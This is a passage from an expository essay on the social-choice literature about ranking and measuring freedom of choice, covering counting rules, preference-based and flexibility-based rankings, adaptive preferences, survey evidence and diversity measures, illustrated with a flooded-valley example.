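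Philosophers of action disagree about how to count acts even in the simplest cases, such as a driver signaling a turn by putting an arm out of the window. Cote explains that on Alvin Goldman's theory, putting the arm out and signaling are two acts because they have different properties. Since we can describe any movement in indefinitely many ways, the count may have no limit. On Donald Davidson's theory, the driver performs one act, a bodily movement, which has two descriptions. Carter follows Davidson, so new descriptions don't add to his count. The problem remains that a person could make infinitely many movements, because space and time are infinitely divisible.

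Carter's solution is to divide space and time into a coarse grid, with a smallest unit of each, and to tell acts apart by the regions of the grid they occupy. Carter also gives an act extra weight according to the physical extent of its foreseeable consequences. If I can start an avalanche by clapping my hands and you cannot, my freedom to clap counts for more than yours. If two acts would have overlapping results, such as firing the same shot with either hand, Carter counts the overlap only once. Carter believes that this also accounts for variety, because similar acts tend to overlap more than dissimilar ones. Cote disagrees and thinks the approach obscures the link between diversity and freedom. The approach also has odd consequences, since being able to start an avalanche might well count for more than being able to vote.

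Cote asks why Carter needs to count at all, instead of measuring the volume of space and time that a person's acts and their effects could ever occupy. Economists face the same question with budget sets, which contain infinitely many bundles if consumers can buy goods in any quantity. Fayard and colleagues note that counting cannot distinguish between two infinite menus, even when one is plainly better. Pattanaik and Xu later developed a quantity-based approach for infinite sets.

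Volume is the natural candidate for measuring the size of an opportunity set, and with two goods, volume is just area. Suppose flour and milk each cost £1 a kilogram. On a graph with one good on each axis, the bundles a shopper can afford with £10 form a triangle with an area of 50. With £20, the area is 200. This ranks the two shoppers sensibly, but it is less clear that the richer one has four times as much freedom. If the shop runs out of milk, both triangles shrink to lines, which have no area. A shopper who can afford up to 20 kilograms of flour then scores zero, the same as a shopper who can afford none.

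### How a change of grain reverses a count

We can always count the options in a finite menu, but the result may depend on how finely we distinguish them. Fayard and colleagues compare a person who has ten walking routes to work with one who can either walk or cycle, by one route each. The first person has more options if we count routes (ten to two), but fewer if we count means of transport (one to two).

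The same thing can happen in the valley. Suppose the old menu was farming, fishing and grazing, and that farming could mean barley, dairy or fruit. The new menu is six shifts at the cannery, grazing and teaching.

| How the options are listed | Old valley | Town with cannery | Higher count |
|---|---|---|---|
| By occupation and shift | 3 | 8 | Town with cannery |
| By occupation | 3 | 3 | Tie |
| By what a person produces | 5 | 3 | Old valley |

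A finer grain doesn't change the ranking if it splits every option into the same number of smaller ones, because both totals then grow in proportion. Uneven splitting can reverse the ranking whenever the smaller menu contains an option that the larger one lacks. If the smaller menu has *m* options and the larger has *n*, splitting that option into *n* − *m* + 2 variants gives the smaller menu *n* + 1. In the valley, listing seven crops instead of "farming" would give the old menu nine options, against eight for the new one. Ties are even easier to break. The ranking is certain to survive only when one menu contains the other, since every option we split in the smaller menu then splits in the larger one too. So of the 465 comparisons with five options, only the 180 that inclusion already settled survive every change of grain.

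A defender of counting can reply that we should choose a level of detail that suits the purpose and keep to it. Cote points out that we may not care how many different sentences people can say, only whether they can criticise the government. This is reasonable, but, as Cote accepts, it means we must judge what matters before we start counting. The economist Robert Sugden argues that there is no value-neutral way to measure action, and concludes that freedom cannot be measured.

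Carter answers that a measure can be *value-free*, meaning that its definition contains no ethical terms, even if people had ethical reasons for choosing it. The town could decide to list occupations because they matter to people, and then count them without asking which is best. That seems right, but it makes the choice of list as important as the count. The company that wants to build the dam would presumably list the shifts, while the farmers would list their crops. The town would do better to agree on a list before anyone proposes a dam, but it would still have to decide how to count occupations that nobody had thought of at the time.

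## Ranking options by preferences, known and unknown

If we measure freedom by counting options, work in a lethal mine adds as much to it as work in a school. One way to avoid this is to rank menus by what the chooser wants from them. This is easy if we know the chooser's preferences for certain, but then having a choice adds no value. Some economists have responded by combining preferences with a count of options, and others by dropping the assumption that anyone knows what the chooser will want.

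### One known preference

Suppose a person can rank all the options in *X* from best to worst, perhaps with ties. Under the *indirect utility rule*, *A R B* holds exactly when *A* contains an option that the person finds at least as good as everything in *B*. If a number *u*(*x*) represents how good each option *x* is, the value of a menu is the highest *u*(*x*) among its options.

Foster derives this rule from four conditions. Two of them also hold for censored counts: a larger menu never offers less freedom than a part of it, and adding the same option to two menus does not upset their ranking. The other two are new:

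- *Extension*: {*x*} *R* {*y*} exactly when the person finds *x* at least as good as *y*.
- *Composition*: if *A R B* and *A R D*, then *A R* (*B* ∪ *D*).

To prove this, let *a* be the best option in *A*. By extension, {*a*} offers at least as much freedom as any other option in *A* would on its own, so by composition it offers at least as much as all of them together. But *A* contains *a*, so *A* also offers at least as much as {*a*}. The two therefore tie, and any two menus rank in the same order as their best options. The counting rule avoids this result because it violates composition. Under that rule, a single option ties with each of two others taken separately but ranks below the pair.

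Having a choice adds no value when *A* ties with {*a*}. For someone who likes farming best, {farm} is as good as {farm, fish, graze}, so a dam that spared the fields but ended fishing and grazing would leave her no worse off. Sen objected to this view of the budget set. It is also a poor test of whether a change is correctable, because it assumes people are never mistaken about what they want.

The rule also assumes that the person who has the menu chooses from it. Foster points out that if chance picked the option, the person would want a menu with a high average value, and if a mortal enemy picked it, the person would want the worst option to be as good as possible. In either case, a longer menu could be a disadvantage. People who depend on a power company to open a dam's gates are somewhere between these cases and the one the rule describes.

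### Mixing number and quality

One compromise is to give each option a weight and add up the weights. Klemisch-Ahlert (1993), in *Freedom of choice*, characterised the plain count together with a generalisation of it, and Foster describes a version whose weights reflect how desirable the options are. If farming has a weight of 5, fishing 3 and each cannery shift 1, then six shifts, with a total of 6, rank above farming alone but below farming and fishing together, which total 8. Someone has to decide how many shifts count as much as farming. Like the plain count, the weighted sum fails the test of the two cars.

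In work summarised by Foster, Bossert, Pattanaik and Xu (1994) ranked menus by how good their best option is and how many options they have. One of their rankings compares quality first and uses number only to break ties, while another compares number first. If a person prefers farming to fishing and fishing to grazing, {farm} ranks above {fish, graze} when quality comes first and below it when number comes first. A more cautious ranking places one menu above another only if its best option is at least as good and it has at least as many options. With five options and no ties in the person's preferences, this leaves 45 of the 465 pairs of menus unranked, compared with 285 under inclusion.

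Averaging a menu's number of options with the score of its best option would rank every pair of menus, but adding the same option to both can reverse their order. In Foster's example, one menu has three options and a best score of 7, and another has four options and a best score of 5, so their averages are 5 and 4.5. If both gain a new option that scores 8, the averages become 6 and 6.5.

All these mixed rankings, except a weighted sum that gives some options no weight, also count adding the option of being beheaded at dawn as an improvement. Potoms and Lauwers (2012), in *Ranking opportunity sets, indirect utility and indifferences*, avoid this by counting only the best options. Their rule ranks the menu with the better best option higher or, if the best options are equally good, the menu with more of them. Someone with twelve equally good options gains nothing from a thirteenth option of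 being beheaded, but loses something if one of the twelve disappears. Potoms and Lauwers show that their rule and the indirect utility rule share four axioms and differ only over whether two equally good options are better than one. This makes the compromise fragile. If the person came to like one of the twelve options very slightly more than the rest, losing the other eleven would not count as a loss.

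Foster finds it hard to justify such departures from indirect utility without explaining how options a person will certainly not choose could be valuable to her. One possible explanation is that choice has intrinsic value. Puppe and Xu, in *Essential Alternatives and Freedom Rankings*, cite a 1994 paper by Gravel for the idea that this intrinsic value amounts to strict monotonicity, which means that a menu offers more freedom than any smaller part of it, whatever anyone prefers.

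That idea conflicts with letting a complete preference over options settle the value of menus. For someone who would farm either way, the preference makes {farm} and {farm, fish} equally good, but if choice has intrinsic value, {farm, fish} is strictly better. Keeping both ideas requires weakening one of them. If quality always comes first, choice matters only when quality is equal. If more choice can make up for some loss of quality, a person must sometimes think it better to lead her second-favourite life, chosen from a wide menu, than to lead her favourite life when it was the only one available. A ranking of lives alone then can't determine which situation is better for her. She needs to rank lives together with the menus they came from, much like Sen's distinction between *x/S* and *x/T*.

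### Essential options

The central condition in Puppe (1996), *An axiomatic approach to "preference for freedom of choice"*, is much weaker than strict monotonicity. It requires every non-empty menu to contain at least one essential option, whose removal would make the menu worse. Under the indirect utility rule, only the favourite option is essential, provided there is no tie for first place. The condition allows this rule, the cardinality rule and many in between.

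Puppe also proved a dominance result, a sufficient condition for preferring one menu to another, which *Essential alternatives and set-dependent preferences* later generalised to cover drawbacks of choice such as complexity. The reasoning behind a result of this kind is simple if we assume that a menu offers exactly as much freedom as its essential options would by themselves. If the essential options of the combined menu *A* ∪ *B* are all in *A*, then *A* offers at least as much freedom as those options, which offer as much as *A* ∪ *B*, which offers at least as much as *B*. So *A R B*, however many options *B* has. For example, if people who could have every livelihood in the old valley and the new town would only ever need farming, fishing and grazing, all of which the valley offers, then the valley offers at least as much freedom as the town, however many jobs the town has.

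The supposition can fail when options are near-duplicates. A commuter who can choose between a red car, a blue car and a train may lose almost nothing if either car goes, so neither car is essential, but may lose a great deal if both go. A town that checked each proposed loss separately could approve removing one car and then the other without noticing that the two decisions together had eliminated driving.

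The dominance result also doesn't rank two menus when each has some of the essential options. Puppe and Xu study the natural extension, which is to count how many essential options of *A* ∪ *B* each menu contains. This rule gives the plain count when every option is essential, and indirect utility when only one ever is. But it can produce cycles. Suppose that nobody who could teach would ever need a cannery shift, and that otherwise every option is essential. Then three different shifts beat farming and fishing by three to two, farming and fishing beat teaching by two to one, and teaching beats the three shifts by one to zero. A town that exchanged teaching for farming and fishing, those for the shifts, and the shifts for teaching would gain freedom at every step, according to the rule, and end where it began. Puppe and Xu show that only very restrictive conditions rule out such cycles, and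 they take this to suggest that a freedom ranking needs more information than which options are essential.

### Not knowing what one will want

The most convincing account of why unchosen options matter is that people pick from a menu later and do not yet know what they will want. Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, studied someone who chooses between menus now and will choose a single option later. Kreps's axioms concern only this person's ranking of menus:

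- The person can compare any two menus, and the comparisons are transitive.
- A menu is at least as good as any part of it. This is the *preference for flexibility*.
- If adding *B* to *A* makes *A* no better, then adding *B* to *A* ∪ *C* makes that no better either, for any menu *C*.

The last axiom means that something already superfluous stays superfluous as the menu grows. Kreps proved that, with finitely many options, a ranking satisfies these axioms exactly when there is a list of possible later tastes *s*, and a utility *U*(*x*, *s*) of each option under each taste, such that the person ranks menus by

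*V*(*A*) = Σ*ₛ* max { *U*(*x*, *s*) : *x* in *A* }.

To value a menu, one finds its best option for each possible later taste and adds up the values of those options. The theorem shows that anyone who satisfies the axioms behaves as if they had a list of such tastes in mind, but it does not assume that they do.

Suppose a young woman in the valley does not know whether she will love outdoor work or books, and thinks the two equally likely. Option *a* is farming, *b* is grazing sheep, and *c* is teaching. If she loves outdoor work, they are worth 10, 6 and 0 to her, and if she loves books, 0, 6 and 10. The table gives the value of the best option on each menu under each taste, and the last column gives the average of the two.

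| Menu | Best under first taste | Best under second taste | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| {*a*} | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| {*b*} | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| {*a*, *b*} | 10 | 6 | 8 |
| {*a*, *c*} | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| {*a*, *b*, *c*} | 10 | 10 | 10 |

If she could keep only one option, it should be grazing. Yet grazing adds 3 to a menu that has only farming and nothing to one that has both farming and teaching, whereas under a simple count of options it adds the same to each. Kreps's formula also explains why {*a*, *c*} can be better than both {*a*} and {*c*}. This is impossible under indirect utility, which values a menu by its best option, because the best option in {*a*, *c*} must come from one of the two smaller menus.

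The finding that grazing adds nothing holds only if the list of tastes is complete. Suppose there is also a 1% chance of a third taste under which grazing is worth 10 and the other two options nothing, with the remaining 99% split evenly between the original tastes. Then {*a*, *c*} scores 9.9 and {*a*, *b*, *c*} scores 10, so grazing is worth keeping if little enough must be given up to keep it. Someone who had left this taste off the list would have seen no loss in giving up grazing. This is a serious weakness of the approach for people who want to keep mistakes correctable, since they worry mostly about what they have failed to foresee.

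The finding also depends on when she learns her taste. If she must choose a livelihood before she knows, farming and teaching are each worth 5 on average and grazing is worth 6. Adding grazing, the compromise option, to {*a*, *c*} then raises the set's value from 5 to 6, whereas it adds nothing if she can wait. Foster discusses a similar example of Sen's, in which a safe option is valuable only if the choice must be made before the uncertainty is resolved. A town deciding which options to keep would therefore need to know how soon its people will have to choose.

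Sadowski (2009), in *Conditional Preference for Flexibility*, notes that representations in the style of Kreps cannot separate tastes from beliefs about them, so a person's choices between menus do not reveal how likely she thinks each taste is. In the example, every menu would keep the same score if the first taste had a probability of one quarter instead of one half, with its values doubled, and the second had a probability of three quarters, with its values reduced by a third. Sadowski proposes observing how choices between menus vary with outside information. *Contingent preference for flexibility* (2013) proves that such choices determine the person's beliefs exactly when they satisfy a further axiom about which outside events are relevant.

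A preference for larger menus also does not show whether someone values choice instrumentally or intrinsically. The economist Klaus Nehring observes that either motive could lead a person to depart from indirect utility.

### Menus that are better whatever one comes to want

Foster's *effective freedom* relation uses a list of possible preferences but no probabilities. *A* offers at least as much effective freedom as *B* if, under every preference on the list, the best option in *A* is at least as good as the best in *B*. If the best option in *A* is also strictly better under at least one of those preferences, *A* offers more.

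In the example of the young woman, {*a*, *c*} offers more effective freedom than {*b*}, even though her two possible tastes rank the three options in opposite orders. Neither {*a*} nor {*b*} offers more than the other, since each is better under one of the tastes. Sen proposed a stricter relation, which requires a single option in *A* to be at least as good as everything in *B* under all the preferences. This relation suits someone who must choose before learning her taste, but it ranks far fewer menus. It cannot compare {*a*, *c*} with {*b*}, because neither farming nor teaching is better than grazing under both tastes.

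Effective freedom ranks every pair of menus when the list of possible preferences has only one entry, where it is the same as the indirect utility rule, but if the list includes every logically possible preference, it ranks two menus only when one contains the other. Arrow, whose proposal Foster also discusses, thought that a concept of freedom has no practical meaning unless it gives a complete ranking. He assigned each preference a probability and a utility scale, then took the expected value of the best option, as in the table above. This method ranks every pair, but people have to agree on the probabilities and on how much each possible taste should matter.

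Foster also completes the ranking another way, by counting the options in *X* that a menu *covers*. A menu covers an option, whether or not that option is on it, if under each possible preference something on the menu is at least as good. In the example, {*a*, *c*} covers all three options and {*a*, *b*} covers only two. With one known preference, this measure gives the same ranking as indirect utility. When any preference is possible, a menu covers only the options on it, so the measure is the number of options on the menu.

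Arrow's measure can also end up ranking menus by their number of options. Suppose that all rankings of the *n* options in *X* are equally likely, and that the utility of an option is the number of options it beats or equals. The expected value of a menu with *k* options is then (*n* + 1) × *k* / (*k* + 1), which always rises with *k*, but more and more slowly. The old valley, with its three livelihoods, and the town, with its six cannery shifts, grazing and teaching, offer ten different livelihoods between them. The old menu scores 8.25 and the new one about 9.8, so the dam raises the score by less than a fifth, although it more than doubles the number of options. Even that increase is too large, because the calculation treats someone who hates the morning shift as no less likely than anyone else to enjoy the afternoon one. The assumption that all rankings are equally likely therefore favours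 menus whose options are more finely divided, even though it may sound neutral.

### What a reasonable person might want

Pattanaik and Xu proposed in 1998 that the possible preferences should be those a reasonable person might have, whatever the chooser in fact prefers. Potoms and Lauwers describe the rule as counting the options on a menu that are best on that menu under at least one such preference. Adding the option of being beheaded to a menu that already has a decent option therefore does not increase the count.

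This simple version still gives every one-option menu a score of one, because the only option on a menu is always the best one there, so {be beheaded} ties with {teach}. Puppe and Xu set out another of Pattanaik and Xu's rules that avoids this problem. Before counting, the rule removes from each menu any option that no reasonable preference would rank first if it were added to the other menu. Being beheaded is removed because no reasonable person would choose it if they could teach, so {teach} scores one and {be beheaded} scores zero.

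In the valley, which options count depends on the list of preferences. If a reasonable person could prefer a cannery shift to teaching, and different people could reasonably prefer different shifts, all six shifts may count. If no reasonable person would take a shift when they could teach or graze sheep, none of the shifts count. The farmers and the dam company would now disagree about which preferences are reasonable, instead of how to divide up the options.

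There is no accepted account of what makes a preference reasonable. The philosopher Annalisa Costella reviews several in *Adaptive preferences, self-expression and preference-based freedom rankings* (2023). A preference might count as reasonable because it meets an objective standard, because the person could come to hold it, or because enough people in her society hold it. Constanze Binder, whose proposal Costella discusses, instead derives a person's reasonable preferences from her own deeper values or identities. This avoids imposing other people's standards, but the person must know how each of her values ranks the options, and an outside observer must find this out.

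*Freedom and Opportunity* (1999) objects more broadly that measures using fixed preferences, possible future preferences or the preferences of reasonable persons all fail to solve important conceptual problems. Where such measures disagree, they reflect different moral standards for judging the quality of options, not different conceptions of freedom. The article therefore recommends separating questions about the meaning of freedom from questions about the value of menus. A supporter of the option standard can accept this, because whether people still have a *sufficiently rich* menu was always partly a question of value. But she then cannot present the test as a neutral measurement of freedom, and has to defend the moral standard that decides which options are good enough to count.

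### When people adapt to what is left

Preferences are a particularly unreliable guide when the change being assessed also alters what people want. Costella calls this problem the challenge from adaptive preferences, or CAP. In her example, Bob can become a doctor or a farmer and would rather be a doctor. A new government bans medical education, and Bob comes to prefer farming.

Bob's old menu {doctor, farmer} offers more freedom than {farmer} by his original preference, because only the old menu contains his favourite. The menus tie by his new preference, since his new favourite is on both. A ranking that follows his current preferences therefore implies that the ban has not reduced his freedom, simply because he has got used to it. This may be the worst way for a measure to fail if we want mistakes to stay correctable, because a mistake that changed people's wishes to fit it would no longer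 appear as a loss of freedom.

Reasonable preferences were partly meant to solve this problem, on the assumption that adaptive preferences are not reasonable. Costella thinks we don't need them. She argues that actual preferences are good enough if we use them to find out which options help a person express herself, instead of how well each option satisfies her. Choosing a career expresses something about Bob only if he could have turned down another career that meant something different. For Costella, an option adds to this *self-expressive value* if it meets three conditions:

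- The person can compare it, all things considered, with her best option on the menu.
- She is not indifferent between the two.
- It is not *dominatedly worse*, meaning worse than her best option by every one of her cares and concerns.

Being beaten to death fails the last condition, because nothing Bob cares about gives him a reason to choose it. Medicine may still meet the condition after he has adapted. If he now prefers farming overall but still admires doctors, or would still like to heal people, he can show something about himself by turning medicine down, and he loses something if that option is removed.

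This answer works well for people who have made the best of a bad situation, but it seems weaker when the adaptation is complete. If Bob has lost every interest that medicine would serve, medicine is now dominated by farming, and the measure again shows no loss. Foster's relation allows a simpler safeguard, keeping Bob's old preference on the list alongside the new one. Under the old preference, {doctor, farmer} is strictly better than {farmer}, and under the new one the two are equally good, so the larger menu offers more effective freedom. A town could do the same by recording what its people wanted before the dam. This would not work for people who never had the chance to form the old preferences, such as those born after the valley flooded.

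### How people rank menus

In *Freedom counts*, Ferreira, Hanaki and colleagues (2025) tested which of these rules people use. In March 2021 they surveyed 4,902 people in Brazil, China, Colombia, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Portugal, Turkey, the United Kingdom and the United States. Participants read about two identical men, Mr Green and Mr Yellow, who each needed a low-risk operation and four days in hospital to recover. The men's insurance plans let them choose from different hospitals, each with percentage ratings for staff and comfort.

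Each participant compared 15 pairs of menus. For each pair, they said which man had more freedom of choice, which hospital was best, and which man had the better plan, all things considered. Ferreira and colleagues then found which of 23 rules best fitted each person's answers about freedom, and which best fitted their overall judgements, allowing for some random answers.

| Type of rule | Judging freedom | Judging the plan overall |
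|---|---|---|
| Mainly the size of the menu | 68% | 16% |
| Mainly the best option | 11% | 37% |
| Preferences people might reasonably have | 3% | 16% |
| Other rules | 18% | 31% |

The plain cardinality rule alone fitted 38% of participants when they judged freedom. When they judged plans overall, the most common rule was indirect utility, but it fitted only 14%, and answers to that question were less consistent. In one comparison, Mr Green could choose among three mediocre hospitals, while Mr Yellow had a single very good one. About 69% thought Mr Green had more freedom, but about 73% thought Mr Yellow had the better plan. Most people seem to distinguish how much freedom a menu offers from how good it is to have, as many defenders of counting do.

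However, the participants did not judge freedom only by the number of options. When each man had only one hospital and one hospital was clearly better, 42% thought that the man with the better hospital had more freedom, which contradicts indifference between no-choice situations. The participants also paid little attention to variety. Given a menu of two very similar hospitals, 73% thought that adding a third like them increased freedom, compared with 75% when the third was clearly different.

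Ferreira and colleagues also tested whether people value freedom intrinsically. They looked at cases where a participant thought one plan's menu offered more freedom, but the best hospital on the other plan's menu was at least as good. If the participant still rated the freer plan as better overall, they took this as a sign of intrinsic value. Participants did so in 48% of these cases, and 85% of those who faced at least one such case did so at least once. In a harder version of the test, where the best hospital on the freer menu was strictly worse, 34% of those who faced the conflict chose the freer plan at least once.

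The 48% is more informative than the 85% because the average participant faced about seven such cases. Someone who picked one of the three answers at random each time would have had a 94% chance of favouring the freer plan at least once, but would have favoured it in only a third of cases overall. The answers were clearly not random, since fewer than 3% preferred a plan whose only hospital scored 60 on both ratings to one whose only hospital scored 80. Many participants rated a plan more highly for including a hospital that was worse for both staff and comfort than another in the same plan. Uncertainty about future tastes does not explain this either, since nobody would come to want the worse hospital. A few may have reasoned that a longer list was more likely to include a hospital near the patient's home.

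The results were similar in all ten countries, but the participants were judging plans for other people and had nothing at stake. In a laboratory experiment by Le Lec and Tarroux, people who chose for themselves valued a menu less than its best option. Ferreira and colleagues suggest that these people may have been afraid of choosing badly from a longer menu. There are signs of the same worry in the survey. When a plan with two good hospitals gained a third that scored 20 for staff and 30 for comfort, 55% of participants thought it offered more freedom, but slightly more participants thought the addition made the plan worse (28%) than better (25%).

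## Measuring how different the options are

The people Ferreira and colleagues surveyed paid little attention to variety, but most theorists think it should matter a great deal. Cote repeats Norman Daniels's example of a shopper with 21 brands of detergent to choose from, who does not seem much freer than a shopper with seven. In Cote's own example, nearly every affordable restaurant in some Italian cities serves pizza or pasta, while a cosmopolitan city with no more restaurants has Korean, Peruvian and French ones, so its diners have more to choose between. Variety also makes mistakes easier to correct, because someone disappointed by one option tends to be disappointed by a near-duplicate, such as another shift at the same cannery.

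Carter hoped to capture variety through the physical overlap between acts, but Cote's examples count against this. Eating at two pizzerias at opposite ends of town involves different rooms and chairs, while someone at a computer can watch a film, play chess or mark essays with almost the same bodily movements. A *diversity measure* values a menu directly by how different its options are from one another. These measures vary in how much one has to know about the options to use them.

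### Groups of similar options

The least demanding measure needs only yes-or-no judgements about whether two options are similar. In *On diversity and freedom of choice*, Pattanaik and Xu (2000) propose sorting a menu into as few groups as possible, with all the options in each group similar to one another, and then counting the groups. {red car, blue car} forms one group and {blue car, train} forms two. In the town with the cannery, the six shifts form one group, and grazing and teaching form one each, so the town has three groups, the same number as the old valley.

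Similarity is not always transitive. A four-day working week may resemble both a three-day and a five-day week, although those two do not resemble each other. Bossert, Pattanaik and Xu (2002) discuss a case with this structure in *Similarity of Options and the Measurement of Diversity*. If the options are grouped by similarity, the three-day and five-day weeks form two groups, and adding the four-day week still leaves two because it can join either.

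The rule has an axiomatic basis much like that of the cardinality rule. Bossert and colleagues report that it is the only reflexive and transitive ranking that meets three conditions:

- All menus with one option tie.
- Adding an option to a menu of similar options increases diversity if the new option is dissimilar to at least one of them, and otherwise changes nothing.
- If *A* is at least as diverse as *B*, and *C* as *D*, then *A* ∪ *C* is at least as diverse as *B* ∪ *D*, and strictly more diverse if *A* is strictly more diverse than *B*. This applies only where *C* and *D* each consist of similar options, neither overlaps with the menu it joins, and *C* adds a new group to *A*.

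Independence is not on the list, so the rule can rank a car and a train above two cars. But yes-or-no judgements of similarity ignore how dissimilar two options are. If a bus and a glass of wine both count as dissimilar from a train, then {blue train, red bus} ties with {blue train, red wine}, as van Hees (2004) objects in *Freedom of choice and diversity of options*. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson (2010) makes a similar objection in *Freedom of Choice and Expected Compromise*. He pairs a blue train with a red train, then a red bus, then red wine, and the three pairs seem increasingly diverse. But a pair can form only one group or two, so the rule allows at most two levels of freedom and at least two of the pairs must tie. And if every option is dissimilar from every other, the rule only counts options.

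### Ranges

If options have positions on a scale, one can compare menus by how much of the scale they span. Klemisch-Ahlert proposed ranking menus by their range, which in several dimensions means the *convex hull*, the shape a rubber band would make if stretched around the options. Rosenbaum's related proposal, which van Hees discusses, uses only the distance between the two options furthest apart.

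These rankings ignore the options between the extremes. Van Hees imagines a left-right scale of political opinions. People who may express only the two most extreme opinions have the same range as people who may also express many moderate ones. Klemisch-Ahlert accepts this result and argues that freedom of speech depends mainly on the extreme opinions people may express. Van Hees replies that a country banning only far-right opinions would then have less freedom of speech than one allowing only the two most extreme opinions.

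The reply seems decisive for the option standard too. People who correct a mistake often want to move only part of the way along the scale. If the town ranked livelihoods by hours spent outdoors and kept only the first and the last, its measured range would not fall. Klemisch-Ahlert also characterised rankings that settle conflicts between range and number of options, but counting options brings back the problem of near-duplicates.

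### Distances

A fuller approach gives every pair of options a distance. The economist Martin Weitzman (1992), in *On Diversity*, showed how to build a score for a whole menu from such distances. With *d*(*i*, *S*) as the distance from option *i* to the nearest option in *S*, and *S* − *i* as the menu *S* without *i*, the score is

*V*(*S*) = max { *V*(*S* − *i*) + *d*(*i*, *S* − *i*) : *i* in *S* }.

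One way to score a set of options is to remove each option in turn, add its distance from its nearest neighbour to the score of the remaining options, and keep the highest total. Suppose a single option scores 0, and a commuter can walk, cycle or drive. The distance is 3 between walking and cycling, 4 between cycling and driving, and 6 between walking and driving. Removing walking or driving gives a total of 7, and removing cycling gives 3 + 6 = 9, so the set scores 9.

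| Option removed | Score of the remaining pair | Distance to nearest remaining option | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| Cycling | 6 | 3 | 9 |
| Driving | 3 | 4 | 7 |

The menu scores 9. Bossert and colleagues found a quicker way to calculate this. Their method repeatedly removes the option closest to another, records that distance, and adds up the recorded distances. Walking and cycling are both 3 from their nearest neighbour, but cycling is removed first because its next distance is smaller. Removing it adds 3, and the remaining pair adds 6.

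The method needs numerical distances, not just a ranking of them. Someone would have to establish, for example, that driving is twice as far from walking as cycling is, and it is hard to see how anyone could. Even with exact distances, the score can behave oddly. For three options it always equals the largest distance plus the smallest, so moving cycling and driving further apart, from 4 to 5, leaves the score at 9. At the original distances, walking adds 3 to a menu with only cycling but 5 to a menu with both cycling and driving, although one would expect an option to add less as the menu grows.

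These problems disappear if, among any three options, the two largest distances are equal. Suppose a red car is at distance 1 from a blue car, and both are at distance 4 from a train. Removing the options in any order then gives a total of 5. Distances on an evolutionary tree have this property, because two closely related species are equally far from a third that branched off earlier. Weitzman's approach therefore suits species better than livelihoods.

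### Attributes

Nehring and Puppe (2002), in *A Theory of Diversity*, start from the features that options have instead of the distances between them. Each attribute *f* has a weight λ*_f* of zero or more, and the diversity of a menu is the sum of the weights of all the attributes that at least one of its options has:

*v*(*S*) = Σ λ*_f*, over every *f* that some option in *S* has.

Each attribute counts once, no matter how many options share it. Suppose each type of vehicle has a weight of 3 and each colour a weight of 1.

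| Menu | Attributes | Score |
|---|---|---|
| {red car} | car, red | 4 |
| {grey train} | train, grey | 4 |
| {red car, blue car} | car, red, blue | 5 |
| {grey train, blue car} | train, car, grey, blue | 8 |

The first two menus tie. If both commuters gain a blue car, independence requires the menus to still tie, but their scores are now 5 and 8. The blue car adds only its colour to the first menu, but adds both a colour and a type of vehicle to the second. So the measure violates independence where it should. It also avoids the oddity in Weitzman's score, because an option never adds more to a menu than to a part of that menu.

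The approach also explains when distances are enough. In a later survey, Nehring and Puppe, in *Diversity*, define the distance from *x* to *y* as the weight of the attributes that *x* has and *y* lacks. A new option then always adds its distance from its nearest neighbour exactly when the attributes form a hierarchy, in which any two either nest or do not overlap, like "mammal" and "vertebrate". Other patterns allow more complicated formulas. For some patterns, distances between pairs cannot determine diversity at all. Nehring and Puppe give a geometrical example, which we can restate in terms of five jobs:

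| Job | Part-time | Outdoors | Skilled | At night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | no | no | no | no |
| B | no | no | yes | yes |
| C | yes | no | yes | no |
| D | no | yes | yes | no |
| E | yes | no | no | yes |

Any two of these jobs, apart from D and E, differ in exactly two characteristics. The distances between jobs are therefore the same in the menus {A, B, C, D} and {A, B, C, E}. Yet the first menu offers a choice on every characteristic, while the second has only indoor jobs. If each "yes" and each "no" is an attribute with a weight of 1, the first menu scores 8 and the second 7.

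The simplest version of the attribute measure gives no credit for new combinations of attributes. Suppose a town offers badly paid outdoor work and well-paid indoor work. Adding well-paid outdoor work would not raise the score, because the menu already has both attributes, even though it might be the job everyone wants. Giving "well paid and outdoors" its own weight would fix this, and Nehring and Puppe think it natural to treat combinations of relevant attributes as relevant. But the list of attributes then grows quickly. With ten options there are 1,023 possible attributes, one for each non-empty group of options that might share something, compared with at most 90 distances between pairs.

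The measure can help identify which options are most worth saving when others may disappear. Nehring and Puppe consider a choice between saving a rhinoceros species, whose relatives are all endangered, and an unusual species with many fairly distant relatives. The unusual species adds more diversity today, but the rhinoceros may be worth more in the long run because it could become the only animal with the attributes that rhinoceroses share. The expected value of saving an option is the sum of its attributes' weights, each multiplied by the chance that nothing else will have that attribute. If river fishing has a weight of 3 and there is a 90% chance that a neighbouring river will stay open, saving the town's own river is worth 0.3. If the chance falls to 20%, saving it is worth 2.4.

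All this assumes that adding an option never makes a menu less diverse. Nehring and Puppe contrast this "absolute" conception of diversity with a "relative" one, on which near-copies can make a collection less diverse. They suggest that the relative conception may make sense if people only ever see a sample. For example, a job-seeker might see only two vacancies, drawn at random and possibly the same one twice. If the vacancies are one teaching post and one cannery shift, she has a 75% chance of seeing the teaching post. If there are six cannery shifts, the chance falls to about 27%, even though the teaching post is still available.

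### Van Hees's impossibility results

A less radical repair would keep Pattanaik and Xu's original method and change only the independence axiom, so that the effect of a new option depends on how far it is from each menu. Van Hees's version, *restricted independence*, has two parts:

- If *A* and *B* tie, then after the same new option joins both, *A* offers at least as much freedom as *B* exactly when the option is at least as far from *A* as from *B*.
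- If *A* offers strictly more freedom than *B*, and the new option is at least as far from *A* as from *B*, then *A* still offers strictly more once both have it.

This seems to suit the case of the two cars, but it requires a way to measure the distance between an option and a whole menu. Van Hees shows that the obvious ways lead to contradictions or implausible results.

Suppose the options are holidays in Greece lasting one, two, three or four weeks, and the distance from a holiday to a menu is the difference in weeks between that holiday and the nearest one on the menu. All single-option menus tie, so {1} *I* {4}. A three-week holiday is further from {1} than from {4}, so adding it gives {1, 3} *P* {3, 4}. A two-week holiday is one week from the nearest option on each of these menus, so adding it preserves the ranking, and {1, 2, 3} *P* {2, 3, 4}. The two holidays can also be added in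 the opposite order. A two-week holiday is further from {4} than from {1}, so adding it first gives {2, 4} *P* {1, 2}. A three-week holiday is one week from the nearest option on each of these menus, so adding it gives {2, 3, 4} *P* {1, 2, 3}, which contradicts the first result.

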